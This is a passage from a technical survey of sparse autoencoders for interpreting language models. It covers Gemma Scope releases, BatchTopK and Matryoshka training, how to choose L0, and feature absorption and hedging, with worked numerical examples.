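The main Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlap. Counting versions with different sparsity, it has over 2,000 SAEs. The narrowest SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 1 million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion.

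Gemma Scope used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Much of the engineering concerned storage, because SAEs train on activations, which take up far more space than text. Eight billion activation vectors from one site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes to disk. The team calculated that storing the activations for up to 100 days would cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again once. Because the SAEs are so shallow, reading the data could limit training speed, so several training runs shared each stream of activations.

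Reconstructions of the residual stream raised the subject model's loss more than reconstructions of the other two sites, although the share of unexplained variance was about the same. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, while a single block adds only a small part of the stream's contents.

The results also depended on the text. Reconstruction was worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of parliamentary proceedings, probably because the SAEs were trained mainly on English. Reconstruction error was close to zero on the first tokens of a passage and then rose quickly, so tests on very short passages make an SAE look better than it is. Judging by the increase in loss, SAEs trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model's answers as SAEs trained on the chat model itself.

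The team trained a series of SAEs on the residual stream, doubling the width each time from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0, and most of their latents fired more rarely. A cluster of latents that fired very often remained at every width, though one might have hoped that feature splitting would break them up as width increased.

As evidence of interpretability, Lieberum and colleagues reprinted the results of the two JumpReLU studies. Those studies covered SAEs with 131,000 latents on three layers of one model, so they provide little evidence about the SAEs with 1 million latents or those for the 27-billion-parameter model. The release let other groups run interpretability tests, including later measurements of how reliably its latents fire on new text.

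### What changed for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) keeps most of the earlier recipe, including the JumpReLU function and the bandwidth of 0.001, but changes the loss in several ways.

**A target for L0.** The original loss, like an L1 penalty, doesn't let researchers set L0 directly. The new penalty is

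λ(2/T)(L0 − T)²

where T is the target. With T = 50, an L0 of 40 and an L0 of 60 both cost 4λ, so training pushes L0 towards the target from either side. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tested a similar penalty in 2024 and found about the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as with the linear one.

A latent's firing frequency is its average contribution to L0 over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can also provide a gradient for the frequency. McDougall and colleagues used this to add a second penalty aimed at the most frequent latents. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They didn't compare the result with Gated SAEs in their evaluations, so it is still uncertain whether the penalty makes reconstruction worse.

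The SAEs also use Matryoshka training, which *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes as training across several nested widths at once. Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* web page that this helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws". McDougall and colleagues are more cautious and list whether it helps with feature splitting as an open problem.

**Training on the subject model's output.** For a few SAEs, they added a short final phase that minimizes

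(MSE + αβ·KL)/(1 + β)

Here MSE is the reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the subject model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The factor α rescales KL to the same size as MSE, so β = 1 gives the two equal weight and β = 0 gives ordinary training. The KL term is meant to favor latents that matter for the model's predictions, which training on reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee.

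The few SAEs for chat models in the first release were trained from scratch on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. The new ones start from the base model's SAEs and continue training on the chat models' answers to real user prompts.

The release also includes models that span several layers, among them cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. To save compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized these from trained single-layer models. Simply joining the single-layer models produced many latents for the same concept at different layers, so when they chose a latent, they excluded its closest match in every later layer.

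In Gemma Scope 2, most layers have SAEs with widths of 16,000 and 256,000 latents and target L0s of about 10 and 100. Four layers per model also have widths of 64,000 and, for the residual stream only, 1 million, with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and a medium L0 of 30 to 60 for most tasks. The medium setting exists only at those four layers, so anyone analysing the other layers has to use a sparser or denser SAE than Google recommends.

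McDougall and colleagues replaced human raters with an automated classification test. A language model sees passages on which a latent fires and passages on which it doesn't, writes a description, and then sorts a shuffled list of passages into the two groups. Latents that fired more often scored slightly lower. Raising L0 or widening the dictionary improved reconstruction without significantly affecting the scores.

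This is some of the more direct evidence that latents stay interpretable as the dictionary grows, but the scores come from SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, so they do not show whether this holds as the subject model grows to 27 billion parameters. The test may also be lenient towards broad descriptions. If few of the non-firing passages fit a description, the language model can sort the list correctly even when the latent responds to something much narrower. Gao and colleagues expected the problem of overly broad descriptions to get worse in wide SAEs.

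By this time the team's priorities had shifted. McDougall and colleagues write that they are interested in large-scale circuit analysis and practical uses of SAEs, but less excited about researching new SAE architectures.

### A wider dictionary that did worse

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba applied the JumpReLU method to Qwen3 chat models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and on the residual stream in the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. They used open training text, a bandwidth of 0.001 and target L0s of 80 and 160.

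On the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, a dictionary of 65,000 latents recovered the model's performance less stably across layers than one of 16,000 at the same L0. In the attention block of layer 2, the wider dictionary also explained relatively little of the variance at both values of L0. The Gemma Scope series had shown that wider SAEs reconstruct better, but only for the residual stream.

He and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the wider dictionary splits stable attention features into finer and less consistent ones, and that specific latents absorb part of the role of general ones. Too little training could also explain the result. Both dictionaries were trained on 5 billion tokens, whereas Lieberum and colleagues had trained their 65,000-latent SAEs on twice as many tokens as their 16,000-latent ones, and Gao and colleagues had found that wider SAEs need more tokens to converge.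 Training the wider dictionary for longer would help separate the two explanations.

Alibaba's attention SAEs also recovered performance less well than its SAEs for the other two sites, whereas in Gemma Scope the residual stream SAEs caused the largest increase in loss. DeepMind read the attention output before the block's final matrix and Alibaba read it after, and the two teams also used different subject models and training text. The site that is hardest to reconstruct in one model family may therefore not be the hardest in another.

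Despite its title, the paper evaluates only reconstruction and one steering experiment, leaving a broad test of interpretability to future work. He and colleagues chose a latent linked to refusals and added its decoder direction to the residual stream. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, this raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 69% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. The direction therefore seems to promote refusal in general more than the recognition of harmful requests.

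## BatchTopK autoencoders and how many latents should fire

JumpReLU autoencoders let the number of active latents vary between tokens, but researchers have to tune a penalty to reach the average they want. TopK autoencoders reach that average exactly by giving every token the same number of active latents. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, which sets the average directly and still lets the number vary between tokens.

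### One budget for the batch

For a batch of B tokens, BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest pre-activations in the entire batch and sets the rest to zero. The encoder, the decoder, the reconstruction loss and the AuxK loss term that discourages dead latents are the same as in a TopK autoencoder.

With k = 2, the two-token example has a budget of four active latents. The four largest pre-activations are 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and three of them belong to token A:

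| Encoder | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

BatchTopK keeps the 0.4 on token A and drops the weaker 0.3 on token B, and the average is still two latents per token.

*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses the difference between TopK and BatchTopK in terms of Lagrange multipliers, which act as a penalty on each additional active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each token, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. The same analysis shows that BatchTopK treats the number of active latents on each token as a draw independent of the neighbouring tokens.

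### The threshold after training

Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If the batch held two copies of token B instead of A and B, the four largest pre-activations would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, so B's latent at 0.3 would fire, although it was zeroed when B was batched with A. This would make a single sentence awkward to analyse, because its active latents would change with the other text in the batch.

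After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch selection with a fixed threshold. They set it to the average, over a number of batches, of the smallest activation that survives in each. The two small batches above would give 0.4 and 0.3, so the threshold would be 0.35. Token A would then always keep three latents and token B one. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU encoder with a single threshold for all latents, whereas DeepMind's version learns a separate one for each latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains all its SAEs with exact batch selection and uses a fixed threshold afterwards.

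### Better reconstruction, untested interpretability

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 3,072 to 24,576, and at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a width of 16,384. They set k to 16, 32 or 64 and tuned the penalty of the JumpReLU SAEs to give similar L0 values. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens.

On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK generally had lower reconstruction error and downstream loss than TopK at every width, and it beat JumpReLU on both measures at all three values of k. On Gemma 2 2B, it again beat TopK, and it had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU but lower downstream loss only at k = 16. The JumpReLU baseline may have been at a disadvantage, since DeepMind trained its own JumpReLU SAEs on eight times as many tokens.

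In the trained SAEs, some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information.

Bussmann and colleagues measured reconstruction error, downstream loss and sparsity, but not interpretability. They expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar, and that is plausible. Later work on the choice of k gives a reason to distrust reconstruction error at the settings they used.

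### Why a small L0 rewards mixed latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that when fewer latents can fire than there are features present, training favors latents that blend several features. They dispute two assumptions implicit in most comparisons of SAEs, which plot reconstruction error against L0. The first is that any reasonably small L0 is acceptable, and the second is that lower error at the same L0 is always better.

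For example, suppose that f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular feature directions, each with strength 1 when present. Only f₁ is present on 40% of tokens, both are present on another 40%, and neither is present on the remaining 20%. The average token has 1.2 features, but the SAE can fire only one latent. One candidate latent points along f₁, and another points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂, rescaled to length one.

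| Features present | Share of tokens | Squared error, latent for f₁ | Squared error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ only | 40% | 0 | 0.31 |
| f₁ and f₂ | 40% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The mixed latent adds some f₂ where there is none, but it recovers most of the f₂ that the correct latent misses, so it cuts the average error by more than 60%. If two latents could fire, a correct pair would reconstruct every token perfectly, so mixing would not reduce the error.

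The calculation keeps the SAE's second latent fixed along f₂, where it never fires. If training could also move that latent, pointing it along f₁ + f₂ would bring the error to zero. The dictionary would then have one latent for f₁ alone and one for the combination, but none for f₂.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the pressure exists for any number of features. Turning a latent by a small amount ε towards a missing feature reduces the error in proportion to ε on tokens where both features are present, and raises it only in proportion to ε² on other tokens. For small ε the reduction outweighs the increase, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even when training starts there.

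They confirmed this in a toy model with five features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. The researchers then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents. The latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the shared one. They picked up a negative component when the correlation was negative and none when it was zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect negative components to be especially common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

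The proof does not quite match these experiments, since it implies a positive component for any two features that ever occur together, even if they are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. They probably differ because the proof leaves out the constant vector that an SAE adds to every reconstruction. This vector can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a latent gains only by correcting for the difference from that average, which has the same sign as the correlation.

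### The correct dictionary loses the comparison

A larger toy model had 50 features, of which about 11 were present at a time. With L0 set to 11, the SAE learned all 50. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were the worst affected. With L0 at 18, the SAE also learned some latents incorrectly, but many were still correct.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features, so they could build a correct SAE by hand and compare it with the trained one. At an L0 of 5, the squared error was 4.88 for the correct SAE and 2.73 for the trained one, whose latents mixed the features. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a post that accompanies the paper, shows that at the extreme of an L0 of 1, the trained latents bear almost no relation to the true features and still reconstruct better. Anyone who chose between the two SAEs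 from a plot of error against L0 would therefore reject the correct one.

Starting training with too low an L0 also caused lasting errors. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many incorrect latents, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the correct features. Llama Scope's schedule lowers k early in training, which is the safer direction.

An earlier forum post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, tried training with two values of k at once, adding the losses for k = 4 and k = 8 in a toy model with five features present on average. With equal weights, some mixing of features remained. With 20 times as much weight on the larger k, the SAE recovered every feature. The Multi-TopK loss of Gao and colleagues, which served a different purpose, gives the larger k only an eighth as much weight as the smaller. The weight of 20 was found by trial and error on data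 with known features, so it doesn't indicate the right weight for a language model.

### Finding the right L0 without knowing the features

In a language model, nobody knows how many features are present on a token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure that uses only the decoder. They average the absolute cosine similarity between every pair of decoder columns. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap. Two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a similarity of 0.09. In the toy model with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0.

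They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B over a wide range of L0. As an independent check, they tested the SAEs on more than 100 classification tasks, giving a simple classifier only a few latents. At layer 7 of the Llama model, the similarity had a clear minimum. At layer 5 of the Gemma model, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that. In both models, classification was best at an L0 of about 200, just above the point where the similarity began to rise steeply.

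Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200 to 250. Bussmann and colleagues had compared BatchTopK with its rivals on the same layer, at values of k between 16 and 64. Their SAEs were half as wide, which should lower the right L0 somewhat, but probably not to 64. BatchTopK's better reconstruction there could therefore come partly from mixing features more effectively. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. Google's model card for Gemma Scope 2 recommends an L0 of 30 to 60, and Llama Scope used 50.

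JumpReLU SAEs did about as well as BatchTopK at low L0 but much better when L0 was too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because a single threshold cannot suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, the overlaps between BatchTopK latents and the activations suggested some latents were firing too often while others were still firing too rarely.

### How firm is the case for a higher L0?

The mechanism is well established in toy models and has some independent support from real ones, since Gao and colleagues' probes on GPT-2 small also improved and then declined as k grew. The figure of 200 is less certain. In the toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the minimum of the similarity curve, but for language models they use the "elbow" where the curve turns upward, which takes some judgment to locate. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low, and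 say it tracks classification less well at high L0. They also tested only a few layers.

The right L0 also depends on dictionary width. When the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most frequent features were present on average. Even at that L0, some mixing of features remained because the dictionary was too narrow. A good L0 for 32,768 latents may therefore be too low for a million.

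A reader of the forum post agreed that a correct L0 should exist if the aim is to extract the model's true features, but asked what would happen if there were almost infinitely many such features, each rarer than the last. (The reader later said the question had confused L0 with width.) The reply was that even with infinitely many features, only a small number should be present on any one input. This assumes a clear difference between present and absent features. If many features are faintly present on every token, there may be no single correct L0.

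Classification is also only one use of an SAE. The language-model experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* do not test how well people or models can describe the latents. Earlier TopK results from OpenAI and Anthropic favored a smaller k on that measure. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a related trade-off on synthetic data. Raising L0 made latents fire on more of the tokens where their feature was present, but also on more of those where it was absent. Someone who needs few false alarms may therefore prefer a lower L0 than someone who needs to catch every case.

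### Sharing the budget by complexity or by layer

BatchTopK gives more latents to the tokens with the largest pre-activations. *AdaptiveK* (2025) instead predicts how many a token needs. A linear probe estimates the complexity of the text from the activation, and a smooth function converts this estimate into a k between a set minimum and maximum. The SAE then applies ordinary TopK with that k. Other text in the batch doesn't affect k, which depends only on the token's own activation. The formula assigns more latents to texts with higher complexity scores, so the higher number of latents is not evidence that these texts contain more features.

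*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total number of latents that fire for each token but lets the number in each layer vary. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks from their inputs. For each token, the method pools the latents of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and keeps the 360 that would contribute most, as measured by activation times decoder length.

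They compared this with three alternatives, each with 32,768 latents per layer. The replacement score in the last column, averaged over 100 prompts, is the share of influence on the model's answer that runs from the prompt entirely through latents, without passing through reconstruction errors.

| Method | L0 | Unexplained variance | Dead latents | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 |
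| TopK, 10 latents in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 27.0% | 3.0% | – |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK, with thresholds | 289 | 29.0% | – | 0.578 |

With 10 latents in every layer, the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct, with over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK gave 12 to 14 latents to most of the layers from 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, to the last layer. Reconstruction improved in 27 layers and got worse in the final nine. Overall, unexplained variance fell by only about half a percentage point.

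JumpReLU's result looks more like a training failure than a fair measure of the method. The autoencoder missed its target of 360 active latents, and far more of its latents died than in DeepMind's experiments. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU very sensitive to how quickly the penalty reduced L0.

The BatchTopK variant did slightly better than Cross-Layer TopK in training but lost its lead once thresholds replaced the batch selection. Zhuo and colleagues set each latent's threshold to the average of its smallest surviving activation in each batch where it fired. Because this excluded batches where the latent never fired, the average came from text on which it was unusually active. The thresholds ended up too high, especially for rare latents, and L0 fell from 360 to 289. Bussmann and colleagues had used one threshold for the whole dictionary, and every batch helps to determine it, so this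 bias should not affect their version.

Zhuo and colleagues measured reconstruction, circuits and training speed, but not whether individual latents are easy to interpret. They also left open whether 360 is the right total number of active latents. When they varied the average number per layer from 5 to 20, each doubling lowered the unexplained variance by about 9%, so a researcher couldn't choose a stopping point from reconstruction error alone.

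## Matryoshka autoencoders and the loss of general latents

Even with a suitable L0, an SAE can lose latents for general concepts as its width increases. A narrow SAE may have one latent for words that start with S, while a wider one has no latent that fires on all of them. Researchers distinguish three kinds of mismatch between latents and concepts.

*Feature splitting* replaces a general latent with several specific ones. In a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. Both latents are easy to recognize, and together they cover the concept, so the researchers don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem.

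In *feature absorption*, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs it should cover. For example, a latent for words starting with S fails to fire on "short" because a latent for the word "short" also encodes its first letter.

*Feature hedging* happens when the SAE has too few latents and one of them picks up part of a feature that has no latent of its own. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe an SAE with a latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which web pages use to link to other files. When they added one more latent and continued training, the new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets, and the "rel" latent lost a component in the new latent's direction.

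| | What happens to the general latent | Cause | Gets worse when the SAE is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several specific latents replace it | Sparsity | Wider |
| Absorption | It stops firing on some cases | Sparsity | Wider |
| Hedging | It picks up part of another feature | Reconstruction error | Narrower |

### A latent for S that misses "short"

Measuring absorption requires a concept whose presence on each token is known, such as a word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by solved examples, and recorded the residual stream at the word being spelled. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on these activations and looked for the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

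In a layer-3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, the latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the latent's firings that fall on S words) and recall (the share of S words on which it fires). The latent did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead.

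The decoder direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation. Ablating it damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's decoder column, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" latent.

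The Arabic latent's failure to fire on "al-", where another Arabic latent fired instead, may have been an early case of the same thing.

### Why sparsity favors absorption

Let f₁ be the feature "starts with S" and f₂ the feature "short", with perpendicular directions of length one. Suppose f₁ occurs alone on 30% of tokens, f₁ and f₂ occur together on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest (these frequencies are exaggerated). An SAE with one latent for each feature reconstructs every token perfectly and activates 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 latents per token on average.

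Two changes to the weights reduce the number of active latents on "short" from two to one. Subtracting f₂ from the S latent's encoder direction makes its pre-activation on "short" (f₁ − f₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 0, so it stays off. Adding f₁ to the "short" latent's decoder column lets that latent reconstruct f₁ + f₂ by itself. The error is still zero, and the average L0 falls to 0.4.

Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards this solution pays off. They give the S latent the encoder direction f₁ − δf₂ and the "short" latent the decoder column f₂ + δf₁, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, while the average L1 sum for the two latents is

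p₁ + p₁₂(2 − δ)

where p₁ is the share of tokens with f₁ alone and p₁₂ the share with both. In the example, it falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as δ rises, so gradient descent moves towards absorption.

The proof lets the "short" latent's decoder column grow longer. If every column must have length one, that latent has to activate at √2 (about 1.41) to reconstruct "short" alone, which is still less than the total activation of 2 for two separate latents. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs don't penalize total activation, but they limit the number of active latents, so absorption frees a latent that they can use to reduce error elsewhere.

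The same pattern appeared in a toy model with four features. An L1 SAE learned all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when one specific feature occurred only with a more general one. Absorption was only partial if the general feature's strength varied. The general latent fired at about 0.2 when both features had strength 1, and not at all when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

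*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that an optimal dictionary never contains separate latents for a general feature and a specific one that implies it, unless their directions are identical. Absorption makes the two latents mutually exclusive, and this arrangement is stable. If that is right, training an ordinary SAE for longer or with a better optimizer won't remove absorption, and researchers have to change the training objective.

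### Absorption in hundreds of SAEs

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the latents that together identify the letter, adding one at a time for as long as each raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. This also counts how many latents the concept has split into.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires.
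3. For each such word, estimate how much ablating each active latent would reduce the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect is at least slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine similarity above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. It probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the general latent still fires weakly. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt.

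They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and their own L1 and TopK SAEs for smaller Llama and Qwen models. The rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell.

Raising L0 does not solve the problem, because the first-letter latents tended to have low recall at low L0 and low precision at high L0. No SAE matched the linear probe. F1 was best at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, well below the 200 or so that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for similar models. The best value also varied between letters, and the researchers warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results.

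### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several smaller SAEs, each of which has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the latents and choose a set M of prefix lengths. For each length m in M, the SAE makes a reconstruction from the first m latents only:

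x̂_m = b_pre + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training minimizes the sum of the errors:

L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖² over all m in M, plus α L_aux

where L_aux is the AuxK loss against dead latents and α its weight. For Gemma 2 2B, the prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The SAE selects its active latents once, using BatchTopK over the whole dictionary, and each reconstruction uses those that fall within its prefix.

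To see how this discourages absorption, suppose that the S latent comes first and forms a prefix of its own, with the "short" latent in the full dictionary only. Leaving out the constant vector b_pre, the frequencies above give these average errors:

| Dictionary | Average L0 | Error with both latents | Error with the S latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Complete absorption | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |

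An ordinary SAE is trained on the error with both latents. That error is zero with or without absorption, so training favors absorption, which has the lower L0. The Matryoshka loss adds the error in the last column. If the S latent stays off on "short", its prefix reconstructs neither feature and has a squared error of 2 on that token. If it fires, the prefix misses only f₂ and has an error of 1.

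The same pressure orders the dictionary from general to specific latents. The first 2,048 latents are used in all five reconstructions, and the smallest reconstruction uses only them, so a latent in this group that is useful on many tokens reduces the loss more than one for a single word. The last latents are used only in the full reconstruction, so they can specialize.

Matryoshka training protects a general latent from absorption only if that latent belongs to a smaller prefix than the specific one. If both first appear in the same prefix, every reconstruction includes both or neither, and absorption still reduces the number of active latents. A concept too rare to be learned in a smaller prefix could therefore still be absorbed.

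Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with features arranged in a tree. The general latents of an ordinary SAE stayed off when a more specific feature was present, while those of a Matryoshka SAE kept firing. The same difference appeared in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its latent for female names still fired on both.

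### Results on Gemma 2 2B

For the main experiment, they trained Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and L0 values from 20 to 320. They compared these with SAEs of six other kinds, trained on the same data in the same order. These are the results for BatchTopK, the closest alternative, at an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
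| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The drop in absorption was very large for a drop of two percentage points in explained variance. Downstream loss was comparable with BatchTopK's at the larger L0 values, but training took about 50% longer.

However, both the absorption rate and the number of latents per letter come from the first-letter task, which may make the method look better than it is. Many words share each first letter, so a latent for that letter has a good chance of entering an inner level. The experiment doesn't show how well Matryoshka training protects rarer general concepts.

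The probing test used 35 yes-or-no classification tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. A classifier limited to the single most relevant latent did better with Matryoshka SAEs than with BatchTopK SAEs at every L0, and Matryoshka SAEs beat all the alternatives when L0 was low. Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better on two tests of whether ablating a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that scores from this benchmark suite vary substantially between training runs.

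Bussmann and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to score the interpretability of 1,000 latents from each SAE. Matryoshka latents scored about as well as BatchTopK latents and better than those of many other designs. If the 1,000 latents were sampled at random, only about 31 came from the innermost 2,048 and more than half from the outermost level, so the score is weak evidence about the general latents that the method is meant to preserve. The researchers did not have people rate the latents, and list this as future work.

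In a comparison of SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all the measures as they grew, whereas the other designs often got worse. This is encouraging for keeping latents usable at scale, but the largest of these SAEs has only about 1/500 as many latents as the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. In small models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the features in advance, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the alternatives.

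Reducing the number of levels from five to three improved reconstruction but made absorption worse. Increasing it from five to ten reduced absorption slightly but made reconstruction and automated interpretability scores significantly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that nesting doesn't guarantee that a second training run will find the same general latents.

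### The inner levels are narrow autoencoders

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso object that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, because each inner level is in effect a narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs are prone to hedging.

In the example above, the S latent's prefix has an average error of 0.10 when the latent points exactly along f₁. Turning the latent to about 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ lowers the error to 0.07, for the same reason that mixing features lowers error when L0 is too low. But here the prefix has no latent for f₂, so letting more latents fire would not help. The full dictionary has a separate latent for "short", so its loss pushes the S latent in the opposite direction, and training settles on a compromise.

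To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They also continued training an unchanged copy on the same tokens. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents captured, their decoder columns should differ from the copy's more along the new latents' directions than along random directions. They examined the decoder because absorption changes a general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

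In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more severe at widths of 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width tested. The innermost level of the main Matryoshka SAEs has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging is most severe in ordinary SAEs.

Absorption subtracts the specific feature from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds it, so a suitable balance could make the two faults cancel. Their remedy is to multiply each level's error by a weight β_m. Setting every weight to one gives an ordinary Matryoshka SAE, and setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents.

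For Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, kept absorption low and did better than either extreme on probing, splitting and one of the two concept-removal tests. The other concept-removal test favored higher multiples. They could not explain the difference, since both tests should measure the same thing.

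Bussmann and colleagues had already tried weighting the levels unequally and decided against it. With three levels weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, downstream loss was close to BatchTopK's, but absorption and one concept-removal score got worse. Both studies show a trade-off, and the best weights depend on which fault does more harm in a given use. A single weight per level also can't suit every pair of features, because the right balance differs from pair to pair. *Feature Hedging* suggests learning a separate weight for each latent but leaves this to future work.

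### Penalizing similar decoder directions

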